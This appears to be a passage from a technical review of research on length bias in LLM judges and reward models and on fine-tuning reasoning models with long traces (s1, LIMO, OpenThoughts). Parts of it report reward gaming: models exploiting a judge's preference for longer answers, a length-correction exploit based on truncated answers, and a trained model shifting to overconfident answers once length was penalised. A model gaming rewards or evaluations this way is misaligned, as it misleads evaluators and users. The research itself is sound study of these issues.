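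| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Verbose: raw | Verbose: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
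| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points. It also put a verbose Claude 2.1 ahead of a concise GPT-4 Turbo, although Claude 2.1 won less than a sixth of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo under ordinary prompts. Models trained on different datasets often differ by only a few points, so a modest change in answer length could easily hide or reverse the difference.

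### How the correction works

The correction starts with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, which here predicts the judge's verdicts. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the predicted probability that $m$ wins is

$$q=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

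The function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. In the first term, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the overall strengths of the two models. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length across the test's instructions, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from more text. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi_m$ and $\psi_b$ measure how much each model's chances depend on it.

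Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties once, using all the models on the leaderboard, and fit the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the existing scores.

They then ask what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. In that case $\ell_m-\ell_b$ is zero and the length term disappears. Averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate:

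$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\right]$$

In a hypothetical example, model A was trained on short, careful answers and model B on long, careless ones. On one instruction, A's answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, and B's is one standard deviation longer. The length coefficient is 1 for both models, and the instruction term is zero.

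| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Length term | −0.76 | +0.76 |
| Sum | −1.16 | −0.04 |
| Win probability with the length term | 24% | 49% |
| Win probability without it | 40% | 31% |

The raw score favours B by 25 points, and the corrected score favours A by 9.

The length-controlled score still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%. Dividing a win rate by answer length would not preserve these properties.

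The correction reduces but does not eliminate the scores' sensitivity to the prompt. The standard deviation of a model's scores across the three prompts fell from about 25% to 10% of their mean, but the improvement varied between models. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the gap between the concise and verbose scores narrowed only from 13.8 to 12.2 points. For Alpaca 7B, the verbose score was about one and a half times the concise score both before and after the correction.

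The regression also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most answers to a few characters and leave intact only those that beat the baseline at a similar length. The regression would then attribute all the losses to short length and discount them. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the score was 3.7% without the correction and 25.9% with it. They added a penalty on large length coefficients, which lowered the corrected score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

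### Agreement with human rankings

The researchers checked the corrected scores against human preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Across 38 models, correcting for length raised the rank correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The improvement has a p-value of 0.07, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

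The correction mostly moved proprietary models up, because they tended to write shorter answers. The June 2023 GPT-4 climbed 20 places. Open models that had gone through preference training fell the most, which fits the researchers' suspicion that some of them had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

Arena voters favour long answers too. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the group behind the Arena, added length, lists, headings and bold text to the regression that turns votes into rankings. The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for the other three. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

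The 0.98 correlation is therefore with a ranking by human voters who also favour longer responses. Removing the length effect from the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, could still improve the match if it favoured length more than the voters did.

### When the extra length is useful

A longer answer may contain an example, a warning or a missing step that the user wanted. The regression uses only the verdicts and the lengths, so it can't separate such additions from padding. LMSYS acknowledges in its own analysis that step-by-step reasoning could make an answer both longer and better.

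In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues tested their explanation that judges favour longer answers because they contain more information. When they repeated GPT-4's answer three times, it lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost. Asking for thorough answers raised the win rate, and asking for concise ones lowered it.

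They also asked people to compare these answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones. The third prompt in the table asked for relevance, logic and accuracy as well as detail.

| Prompt to GPT-4 | Win rate with people | Raw win rate with GPT-4 as judge | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

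The raw win rate was closer to people's choices than the corrected score was in all three rows. In the last row, people clearly preferred the new answers, but the corrected score showed no advantage for them. Hu, Song and colleagues consider this an inherent fault of correcting for length afterwards.

Dubois and colleagues describe the equal-length comparison as a simplifying assumption. They treat length as a mediator, a variable through which a model affects the judge's verdict, and want to measure only the effect that does not pass through it. They choose this measure because they think an evaluation should put content before style and its result should not depend heavily on the wording of a prompt. These reasons support their choice, but they don't show that everything a model gains through length is worthless.

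The human comparison shows that the corrected score is a poor predictor of which answer people will choose. It does not refute the length correction, since people saw the answers at their actual lengths and may have had a length bias of their own. The correction removes a false advantage when a training set merely makes a model wordier, but it removes part of a real advantage when the training set teaches the model to include details that users need. To start telling these cases apart, a developer needs both scores and the average answer lengths, and then has to read some of the answers.

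Comparing answers of similar length removes the need for a regression. Hu, Song and colleagues generated reference answers in five length ranges, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and compared each answer with a reference in the same range. The judge's win rates were then within about one point of those from human judges. When people judged, concise answers still won only 30% of comparisons, perhaps because a very short answer can be compared with a reference of nearly 200 words.

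### How preference training lengthens answers

The same bias can affect the training stage that usually follows SFT, because a reward model also learns from comparisons between answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) took fine-tuned 7B LLaMA models and trained them further with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a model to earn more reward. Their preference data came from three sources: people's choices between answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and machine-generated conversations (RLCD).

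To separate length from other improvements, they sorted answers into 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each range. A gain within a range can't come from moving to a longer one. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended on nothing but length:

$$R^{*}(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length. With a target of 120 tokens, an answer of 60 tokens scores 0.5 and an answer of 120 tokens scores 1.

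| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the extra reward came from writing more, and the share from other changes was only about 2%. That figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. In a version that kept the model closer to its starting point, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. The share from changes other than length was highest on Stack, probably because the answers there were already close to the length limit.

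The length-only reward matched the learned reward when judged by simulated annotators, a set of LLM judges that may also favour length. But length can't fully explain this result. On WebGPT, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the SFT model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving far from the SFT model discouraged repetition, so the model learned to lengthen its answers with more descriptive text. Without that penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

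"A Long Way to Go" traces the problem mainly to the reward models. The preference labels favoured the longer answer only 56% to 63% of the time, but the correlation between length and learned reward was 0.55 to 0.72. The reward models therefore learned a strong preference for length from data that favoured it only mildly.

Balancing the lengths in the Stack data worked well. The resulting model wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO, and still beat the standard PPO model in 57% of comparisons. Balancing failed on the other two datasets. On WebGPT it left the reward model barely better than chance at predicting preferences, and on RLCD most of the correlation with length remained.

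Hu, Song and colleagues found a smaller role for length in the Tülu 2 models, which used DPO, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO lengthened the 70B model's average answer from 184 to 267 words and raised its win rate by 8.3 points, or by 7.0 points against references of similar length. The 7B model gained 4.7 points raw and 3.2 with matched lengths. At least by the judge's ratings, most of the improvement therefore remained when lengths were matched.

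### Reward models in 2026

Length bias persists in newer reward models, but it no longer always favours long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems, each with a wrong answer and a correct one, then replaced the correct answer with a wordier version. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the correct ones 171 and the wordy correct ones 477. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases.

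All five models were biased by length. An older model did no better than chance on the ordinary answers but usually chose the correct one when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes rewarded a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

Whether a reward model favours longer or shorter answers also depends on the test. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models that overcorrected on the maths problems, had a positive correlation between reward and length of 0.27 on RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark for reward models. The older model's correlation was 0.61. When Fein and colleagues had the five reward models rank 64 answers to the same prompt, the absolute correlation averaged only 0.10, far below the values from 2023, although the prompts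 and models differ. Removing a direction associated with length from the models' internal representations reduced this average to 0.04.

Suppressing length can also cause new problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

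According to the researchers, the model found another way to earn reward once longer answers were penalized. Shorter answers also leave less room for qualifications and intermediate steps, which might explain some of the same pattern. Either way, a shorter answer alone doesn't show that the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift from one bias to another. They recommend measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) of the trained model's own answers.

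### What users get when a few words would do

Many assistants write far more than a simple request needs. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduced YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts that need only very short answers. Sixty are empty or ambiguous messages such as "help", 126 are questions about a single fact, and 118 are requests for one line of code. Each prompt has a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest that would still be correct and clear.

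A response's YapScore is the number of characters beyond that minimum:

$$\text{YapScore}_i=\max(0,\;L_i-B_i)$$

$L_i$ is the length of the response to prompt $i$ and $B_i$ is the length of the minimal answer. A model could answer "0" when asked for the freezing point of water in Celsius. A 147-character response that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note about impurities has a YapScore of 146. The YapIndex is the average of the median scores in the three categories, so a few very long responses can't dominate the result. It counts only the visible answer, not any separate reasoning trace.

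| Model | Ambiguous message | Single fact | One line of code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 139 | 59 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 49 | 396 | 167 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 172 | 596 | 824 | 531 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 196 | 1,033 | 540 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

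The table shows 8 of the 76 models tested, including the least and most verbose. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least verbose, dates from 2023. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. A correlation that size would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

Developers seem able to change how verbose a model is. GLM-4.7 produces less than a twentieth as much excess text as GLM-4.5, a model from the same family. Models also differ in which requests make them verbose. GPT-4o added few extra characters when asked for a fact but surrounded a line of code with explanation, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were brief with code and wrote the most when the request was unclear.

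YapBench does not measure whether answers are correct, and a learner might welcome an explanation of a command. The tests used no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model), so a finished product may behave differently. Borisov and colleagues tested models available by the end of 2025, so their figures do not cover the leading models of late 2026.

### Shorter answers through training data

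Curating the training data could make a model's answers shorter without a length penalty, though the clearest evidence from 2026 comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI trained such models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on either MAmmoTH-VL, a public collection of image and text data, or a curated version of it. It tested them on 20 benchmarks.

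The report compares the curated 4B model with Qwen3.5-4B, which reasons at length. The curated model averaged about 30 tokens per answer and reached 69.1% accuracy, while Qwen3.5-4B averaged 1,284 tokens and reached 70.4%. DatologyAI estimates that the curated model used 35 times less computation per correct answer. But the two models differ in far more than curation, and their answer lengths overlap too little for the researchers to compare their accuracy at equal length.

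The comparison with the uncurated 4B model better isolates the effect of the data, and the saving in computation is much smaller. The curated model used 2.3 times less computation per correct answer and was 14.2 points more accurate. Since both models have the same number of parameters, these figures imply that the uncurated model's answers were about 1.9 times as long. Across all sizes, the curated models were 17.6 points more accurate at matched length, so their shorter answers did not make them less accurate.

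DatologyAI has a commercial interest in this result, and it describes the intervention as curation of pretraining data rather than SFT data. The benchmark answers are also checkable and often short. A text assistant must also handle requests for essays and advice, and a model trained to answer in 30 tokens could leave out much of what the user wanted.

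## s1 and OpenThoughts: fine-tuning on long reasoning traces

A model that has to answer in 30 tokens has almost no room to work through a hard problem. Reasoning models therefore write a long reasoning trace before they answer, in which they try approaches, check results and correct mistakes. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so a longer trace lets it do more computation on the problem and record intermediate results.

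In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with Claude 3.7, which lets users limit the length of the trace. They used the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem American mathematics exam for strong high-school students. Accuracy rose from 18.0% without a trace to 51.3% with a limit of about 63,000 tokens. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so length bias does not affect the score.

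Long traces also make the number of examples an even poorer measure of a dataset's size. In a sample of 12,000 examples from Guha and colleagues' OpenThoughts3 dataset, the average trace had 11,593 tokens. A thousand traces of that length contain about 17 times as many response tokens as all of LIMA.

### s1 and LIMO: a thousand problems or fewer

In early 2025, two teams tested whether LIMA's result extended to reasoning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them from one large mathematics collection, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a trace and a solution for each. To reduce the pool to 1,000, they first removed failed requests and badly formatted examples, then every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve. Finally, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favouring questions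 with longer traces. The final set covers 50 subjects and includes 384 examples from sources that the team trusted enough to exempt from the later filters.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected 817 problems from tens of millions. They discarded problems that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those that strong reasoning models also failed fairly often. The solutions came from people and several models, including DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Ye and colleagues removed solutions with wrong answers and chose among the rest for clear organisation and frequent checking of earlier steps.

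Both teams fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that had already been instruction-tuned. The table also includes GPQA Diamond, 198 questions from the science test GPQA, and MATH500, 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, tested by the s1 team | – | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
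| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, tested by the LIMO team | – | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1-32B with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Undisclosed | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

After fine-tuning on only 1,000 traces, s1 beat o1-preview, a leading model of late 2024, on both mathematics tests. The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, trained by SFT on 800 times as many examples, still did much better on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether a model trained on 1,000 examples could match it.

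The gap between s1 and LIMO is too small to interpret, since the two teams' scores for the starting model differ by 10 points. On AIME, the s1 team took one answer to each problem, while the LIMO team averaged over 16 answers. The LIMO team's project page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), also reports a score of 44.6% on the 2025 AIME. This score could be lower because the 2025 exam was harder, or because Qwen2.5 had seen some of the 2024 problems in pretraining. These results are for LIMO's first dataset, which the team revised in July 2025.

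Budget forcing, which accounts for part of s1's score, controls the length of the trace without further training. If the trace reaches a set limit, the software inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer. To make the model think for longer, the software blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the added "Wait" and found three. The benefit levelled off after about six extensions, and blocking the marker too often could make the model repeat itself.

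### Selected traces against random, long and varied ones

Muennighoff and colleagues also trained the same model on four alternatives to their 1,000 selected examples. For all the scores below, the reasoning trace was limited to about 30,000 tokens.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 examples spread evenly over subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
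| 1,000 examples with the longest traces | 33.3% | 90.4% | 59.6% |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |
| The selected 1,000 (s1K) | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |

The selected set beat the random one on all three tests, but the largest gap, 13 points on AIME, is a difference of four problems out of 30. The gaps on MATH500 and GPQA were 2.4 and 5.6 points, and both 95% confidence intervals reach zero. Training on even the random set raised the starting model's scores on every test. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that training on traces helps and weaker evidence that careful selection does.

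Training on the full pool took 394 GPU hours, compared with 7 for the selected set, and the scores were similar. The other 58,000 examples may still have helped, because the confidence interval for AIME runs from a 13-point disadvantage for the full pool to a 20-point advantage.

The set spread evenly over subjects did not change the AIME score, probably because it was selected without regard to difficulty and gave mathematics no priority, while AIME tests only hard mathematics. The longest traces did best on GPQA but scored below the random set on AIME, so Zhao and colleagues' rule of choosing the longest Alpaca responses does not reliably apply to reasoning traces. Alpaca's ordinary responses are so short that choosing the longest changes what the model learns to do. Almost all reasoning traces are already long, and an extremely long one may mean that the teacher model's reasoning went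 off track.

Another experiment with s1-32B supports this explanation. When Muennighoff and colleagues sampled answers until one fitted under a length limit, tighter limits gave higher accuracy. They suggest that the model writes short traces when it finds the right approach at once, and long ones when it makes mistakes and has to backtrack. Letting a model write more can therefore help it solve a given problem even if its longest traces are most often wrong.

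### How much the starting model already knew

Muennighoff and colleagues think pretraining had already taught the model to reason, and that their 1,000 examples only activated the ability. They compare this to the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which reprints the s1 comparison, also concludes that reasoning is latent in the pretrained weights.

The most direct evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the LIMO data. It scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for Qwen2.5 trained on the same data. Qwen2.5 was pretrained on more and better mathematics and code. The comparison shows that such a small set can't make up for a weak starting model. It doesn't measure how much each model learned from the 817 examples, because the older one presumably also started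 with lower scores.

A much larger training set can make up for more of the starting model's weakness. Guha and colleagues trained two smaller models on 100,000 of their examples. On MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 43.2% to 83.8% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 70.6% to 89.0%, which narrowed the gap between them from 27 points to 5. On AIME 2024, however, the Llama model stayed 17 points behind.

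Ye and colleagues also compared LIMO with larger datasets, but the evidence that less is more looks weaker here. Training on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath lowered the AIME score from 16.5% to 6.5%. However, those examples contain ordinary worked solutions rather than long traces, so the datasets differ in the kind of response as well as the number of examples.

The other large dataset that Ye and colleagues compared with LIMO, OpenThoughts-114K, does consist of long traces. Their model trained on it averaged 70.4% on AIME 2024, MATH500 and the AMC 2023 competition, while LIMO averaged 81.3%. But Guha and colleagues, who made OpenThoughts-114K, report a mathematics average of 83.7% for their own 32B model trained on it. Differences in training or testing are evidently enough to reverse the ranking.

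Trace quality and length are also hard to separate in LIMO. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 problems into five quality levels and trained a model on each level. The model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than the one trained on the worst. But the best solutions explained and checked each step, while the worst listed a few basic steps, and models trained on better solutions wrote longer responses. Length also complicates a comparison of problem difficulty, in which 500 past AIME problems made better training data than 500 easy ones, because harder problems lead to longer traces. Past AIME problems also resemble those in the evaluation.

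### OpenThoughts: more than 1,000 controlled experiments

Guha and colleagues tested such choices one at a time. For each option, they built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the model's scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They then kept the best option and moved on to the next choice.

The source of the questions made a large difference. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the responses, but the best source of coding questions led to an average score of 38.8 and the worst to 21.6. Combining many sources did not help. A set drawn from the two best coding sources averaged 41.3, compared with 36.4 for a set of the same size drawn from the best 16. One or two sources also worked best for mathematics and science.

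This is weaker evidence against variety than it looks, because the researchers ranked the sources by the same tests they then used to judge the mixtures. A "good" source is therefore partly one whose questions resemble the tests. However, the researchers held back four other tests until the end, and the final model did well on three of them, so the choices were not just fitted to the eight tests used for ranking. The final dataset still covers three broad fields.

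Answer length was useful for choosing questions. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer each candidate question directly, then kept the questions that drew the longest answers. This was the best filter for mathematics and science. For code, having a model rate each question's difficulty worked better. The best filters raised average scores over random selection by about 4% for mathematics and 6% for code.

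The length filter uses one model's short answers to find demanding questions, and another model then writes the training traces. This differs from s1, which chose the longest traces themselves. But the number of examples was fixed and the number of tokens was not, so the chosen questions may also have led to longer traces and more training signal.

Guha and colleagues found that taking 16 different answers to each of a smaller number of questions worked about as well as taking one answer to each of many. They used 16 answers per question to get far more data from a good source of questions. Olmo 3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 use the same approach.

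The best teacher was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, even though DeepSeek-R1 is larger and scored higher on several tests, including by 23 points on a set of engineering entrance questions. Replacing R1's traces with QwQ's raised the student's average by 1.9 points for code and 2.6 for mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they chose responses to fit the base model.

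Changing the teacher model can affect performance more than any filter. The s1 team later released s1.1, which pairs the original 1,000 questions with traces from DeepSeek-R1. In Guha and colleagues' comparison, the switch from Gemini to R1 left the AIME 2024 score at 56.7% but raised the AIME 2025 score from 26.7% to 60.0%. With traces from Claude 3.7, the AIME 2024 score was 40.0%.

### From a thousand examples to 1.2 million

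The final dataset, OpenThoughts3, has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. Guha and colleagues plotted the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct models fine-tuned on increasingly large subsets of this and other public datasets. The OpenThoughts3 curves are generally above the results for s1.1 and LIMO, including at similar sizes, and most keep rising up to a million examples. The scores for four sizes show how much the benefit of more data depends on the test.

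| Examples from OpenThoughts3 | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 70.8% | 24.6% | 36.2% |
| 12,000 | 34.0% | 84.0% | 45.6% | 40.7% |
| 100,000 | 54.3% | 89.0% | 51.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.2 million | 69.0% | 90.0% | 53.7% | 64.5% |

The first 100,000 examples produced almost all of the gain on MATH500, but scores on AIME and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose substantially with more data. Scores on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, did not change with the amount of data.

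These results weaken the claim that a thousand examples are enough for reasoning, at least for a 7B model. They are weaker evidence about the 32B models that s1 and LIMO used, since a stronger model may need fewer examples. The larger sets also came with far more training. Counting repeats, five epochs of the full set come to 6 million examples, while seven epochs of a 1,000-example set come to about 7,000.

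### Traces with wrong answers

Removing incorrect responses brought no significant gain in Guha and colleagues' experiments. They generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions and tried several ways of choosing half of them. Training on a random half gave an average score of 41.6, compared with 40.0 for answers that a GPT model had verified and 41.9 for all 63,200. No filter clearly beat training on all the answers in code or science either.

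The s1 data also contains many errors. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of its answers correct, and the team deliberately kept the rest to teach the process of reasoning.

Kopiczko and colleagues directly tested the effect of training on wrong answers. They had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems, split the traces by whether they reached the right answer, and trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on 400 traces of one kind or the other. The model trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3%, 34.2% and 23.4% for the model trained on right answers.

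One possible reason is that the teacher fails mostly on hard problems, and the student model may learn more from an unsuccessful attempt at a hard problem than from a correct solution to an easy one. A trace with a wrong final answer can also contain thousands of tokens of sound work, whereas in a short factual answer the error can be the entire response.

The finding has limits. When Guha and colleagues compared verified and unverified versions of the earlier OpenThoughts-114K, verification lowered a 7B model's average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32B model's from 62.1 to 64.5. A stronger model may have more to lose from copying mistakes. None of this suggests that accuracy is unimportant when users rely on each statement in an answer.

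### Repeated traces against new ones

To separate the effect of new data from that of extra training, Kopiczko and colleagues varied the number of different examples while fixing the number of parameter updates at 51,200, with one example per update. They trained three base models on data from Olmo 3's Think set, restricted to responses of up to 10,000 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

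| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

With Olmo3-7B, 32 passes over 1,600 traces gave more than twice the accuracy of a single pass over 51,200. The researchers had chosen each model's learning rate to suit the single pass, so the settings did not favour repetition. But Qwen3-4B did best at eight passes and had lost more than half its accuracy by 128.

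The gains stopped at about the time the models had memorised the training traces. After 16 epochs, Olmo3-7B's most likely token matched the training text 98% of the time. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping training when this figure approaches 100%, because held-out loss is no better a guide here than it was with LIMA.

New examples still helped if the model saw each of them often enough. In a second experiment, training for 16 epochs on mathematics solutions from Qwen3-8B gave 26.1% accuracy with 400 examples and 35.5% with 1,600. With solutions from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase made almost no difference (20.6% and 20.8%). More good traces are useful, but a single pass over them misses much of their benefit. This makes the result easier to reconcile with OpenThoughts, where the models went through even the largest set five times.

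### Learning to finish

Repetition helps partly because the model finishes more of its responses, which has little to do with better reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues cut off each response at 30,000 tokens and counted it as wrong if it had no answer by then. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its responses after one epoch on 51,200 traces and about 89% after 32 epochs on 1,600 traces.

Each model gave 792 responses on GPQA. The single-epoch model finished 244 and got 105 right, or 43% of those it finished. A model trained for 16 epochs on 3,200 traces finished 781 and got 317 right, or 41%. Accuracy among finished responses hardly changed, so the gain in correct answers came with the rise in finished responses.

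The reasoning may still have improved. The single-epoch model probably finished the easier questions, so keeping the same accuracy on nearly all the questions would be an improvement. The second model also wasn't just guessing, because random guesses among GPQA's four options would have produced about 134 correct answers on the 537 additional finished responses, and the actual increase was 212.

Both kinds of training contain 51,200 responses, each with one end token, so the number of end tokens can't explain the difference. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that a model has to be trained on the same long traces repeatedly to learn how they end, but they found no definite mechanism. Budget forcing might recover some of the loss without repetition, since it makes a model stop and give its best answer.

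### Why repetition can help reasoning and harm instruction-following

O'Neill and colleagues found that further epochs on narrow customer tasks could sharply lower IFEval scores. This seems to conflict with these results, but their models had already been trained to follow instructions and could lose that ability. Kopiczko and colleagues started with base models, which had much less of that ability to lose, and their data included examples of following precise instructions.

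The two studies also differ in the amount of training. O'Neill and colleagues' IFEval results come from adding epochs on the same data, which adds updates and can move the model further from its starting point. Kopiczko and colleagues kept the number of updates constant, so each additional epoch meant fewer distinct examples.

Trace length may also matter. A model may need more than one pass over a long trace to learn its many steps or an ending that comes so late. It can learn the form of a short customer reply much sooner, so further passes help less.

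The measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. Kopiczko and colleagues tested for lost abilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and found that repetition caused less loss than a matching amount of new data. They scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, without having the model write a response. A model could therefore keep its MMLU score while getting worse at writing exactly three paragraphs on request. Their results support repetition for learning to reason, but they don't show that it is safe for a general assistant.

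### The cost of long traces

Shortening reasoning traces saves computation but can make the fine-tuned model much less accurate. Guha and colleagues removed passages of self-reflection from 12,000 examples by searching for phrases such as "but wait", which reduced the average trace from 11,593 tokens to 328. Training on the shortened traces instead of the full ones lowered the model's AIME 2024 score from 34.0% to 5.0% and its MATH500 score from 84.0% to 61.8%, which was below its score before fine-tuning. Such heavy cutting may also have removed steps that the rest of the argument needed. Dropping only the examples with traces over 8,192 tokens lowered the AIME score less, to 22.0%, but it also left fewer examples and probably removed many of the hardest problems.

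However, long traces can make a model worse to talk to. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI's report on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, describes an attempt to improve the chat versions by adding long traces to their SFT data. Larger shares of traces raised scores on science and mathematics benchmarks, but also led to long internal monologues, repeated doubts and changes of direction in the visible answers. The developers judged this unnatural for a general chat model. The report gives no scores for the experiment, so it doesn't show what share of traces would have been acceptable.

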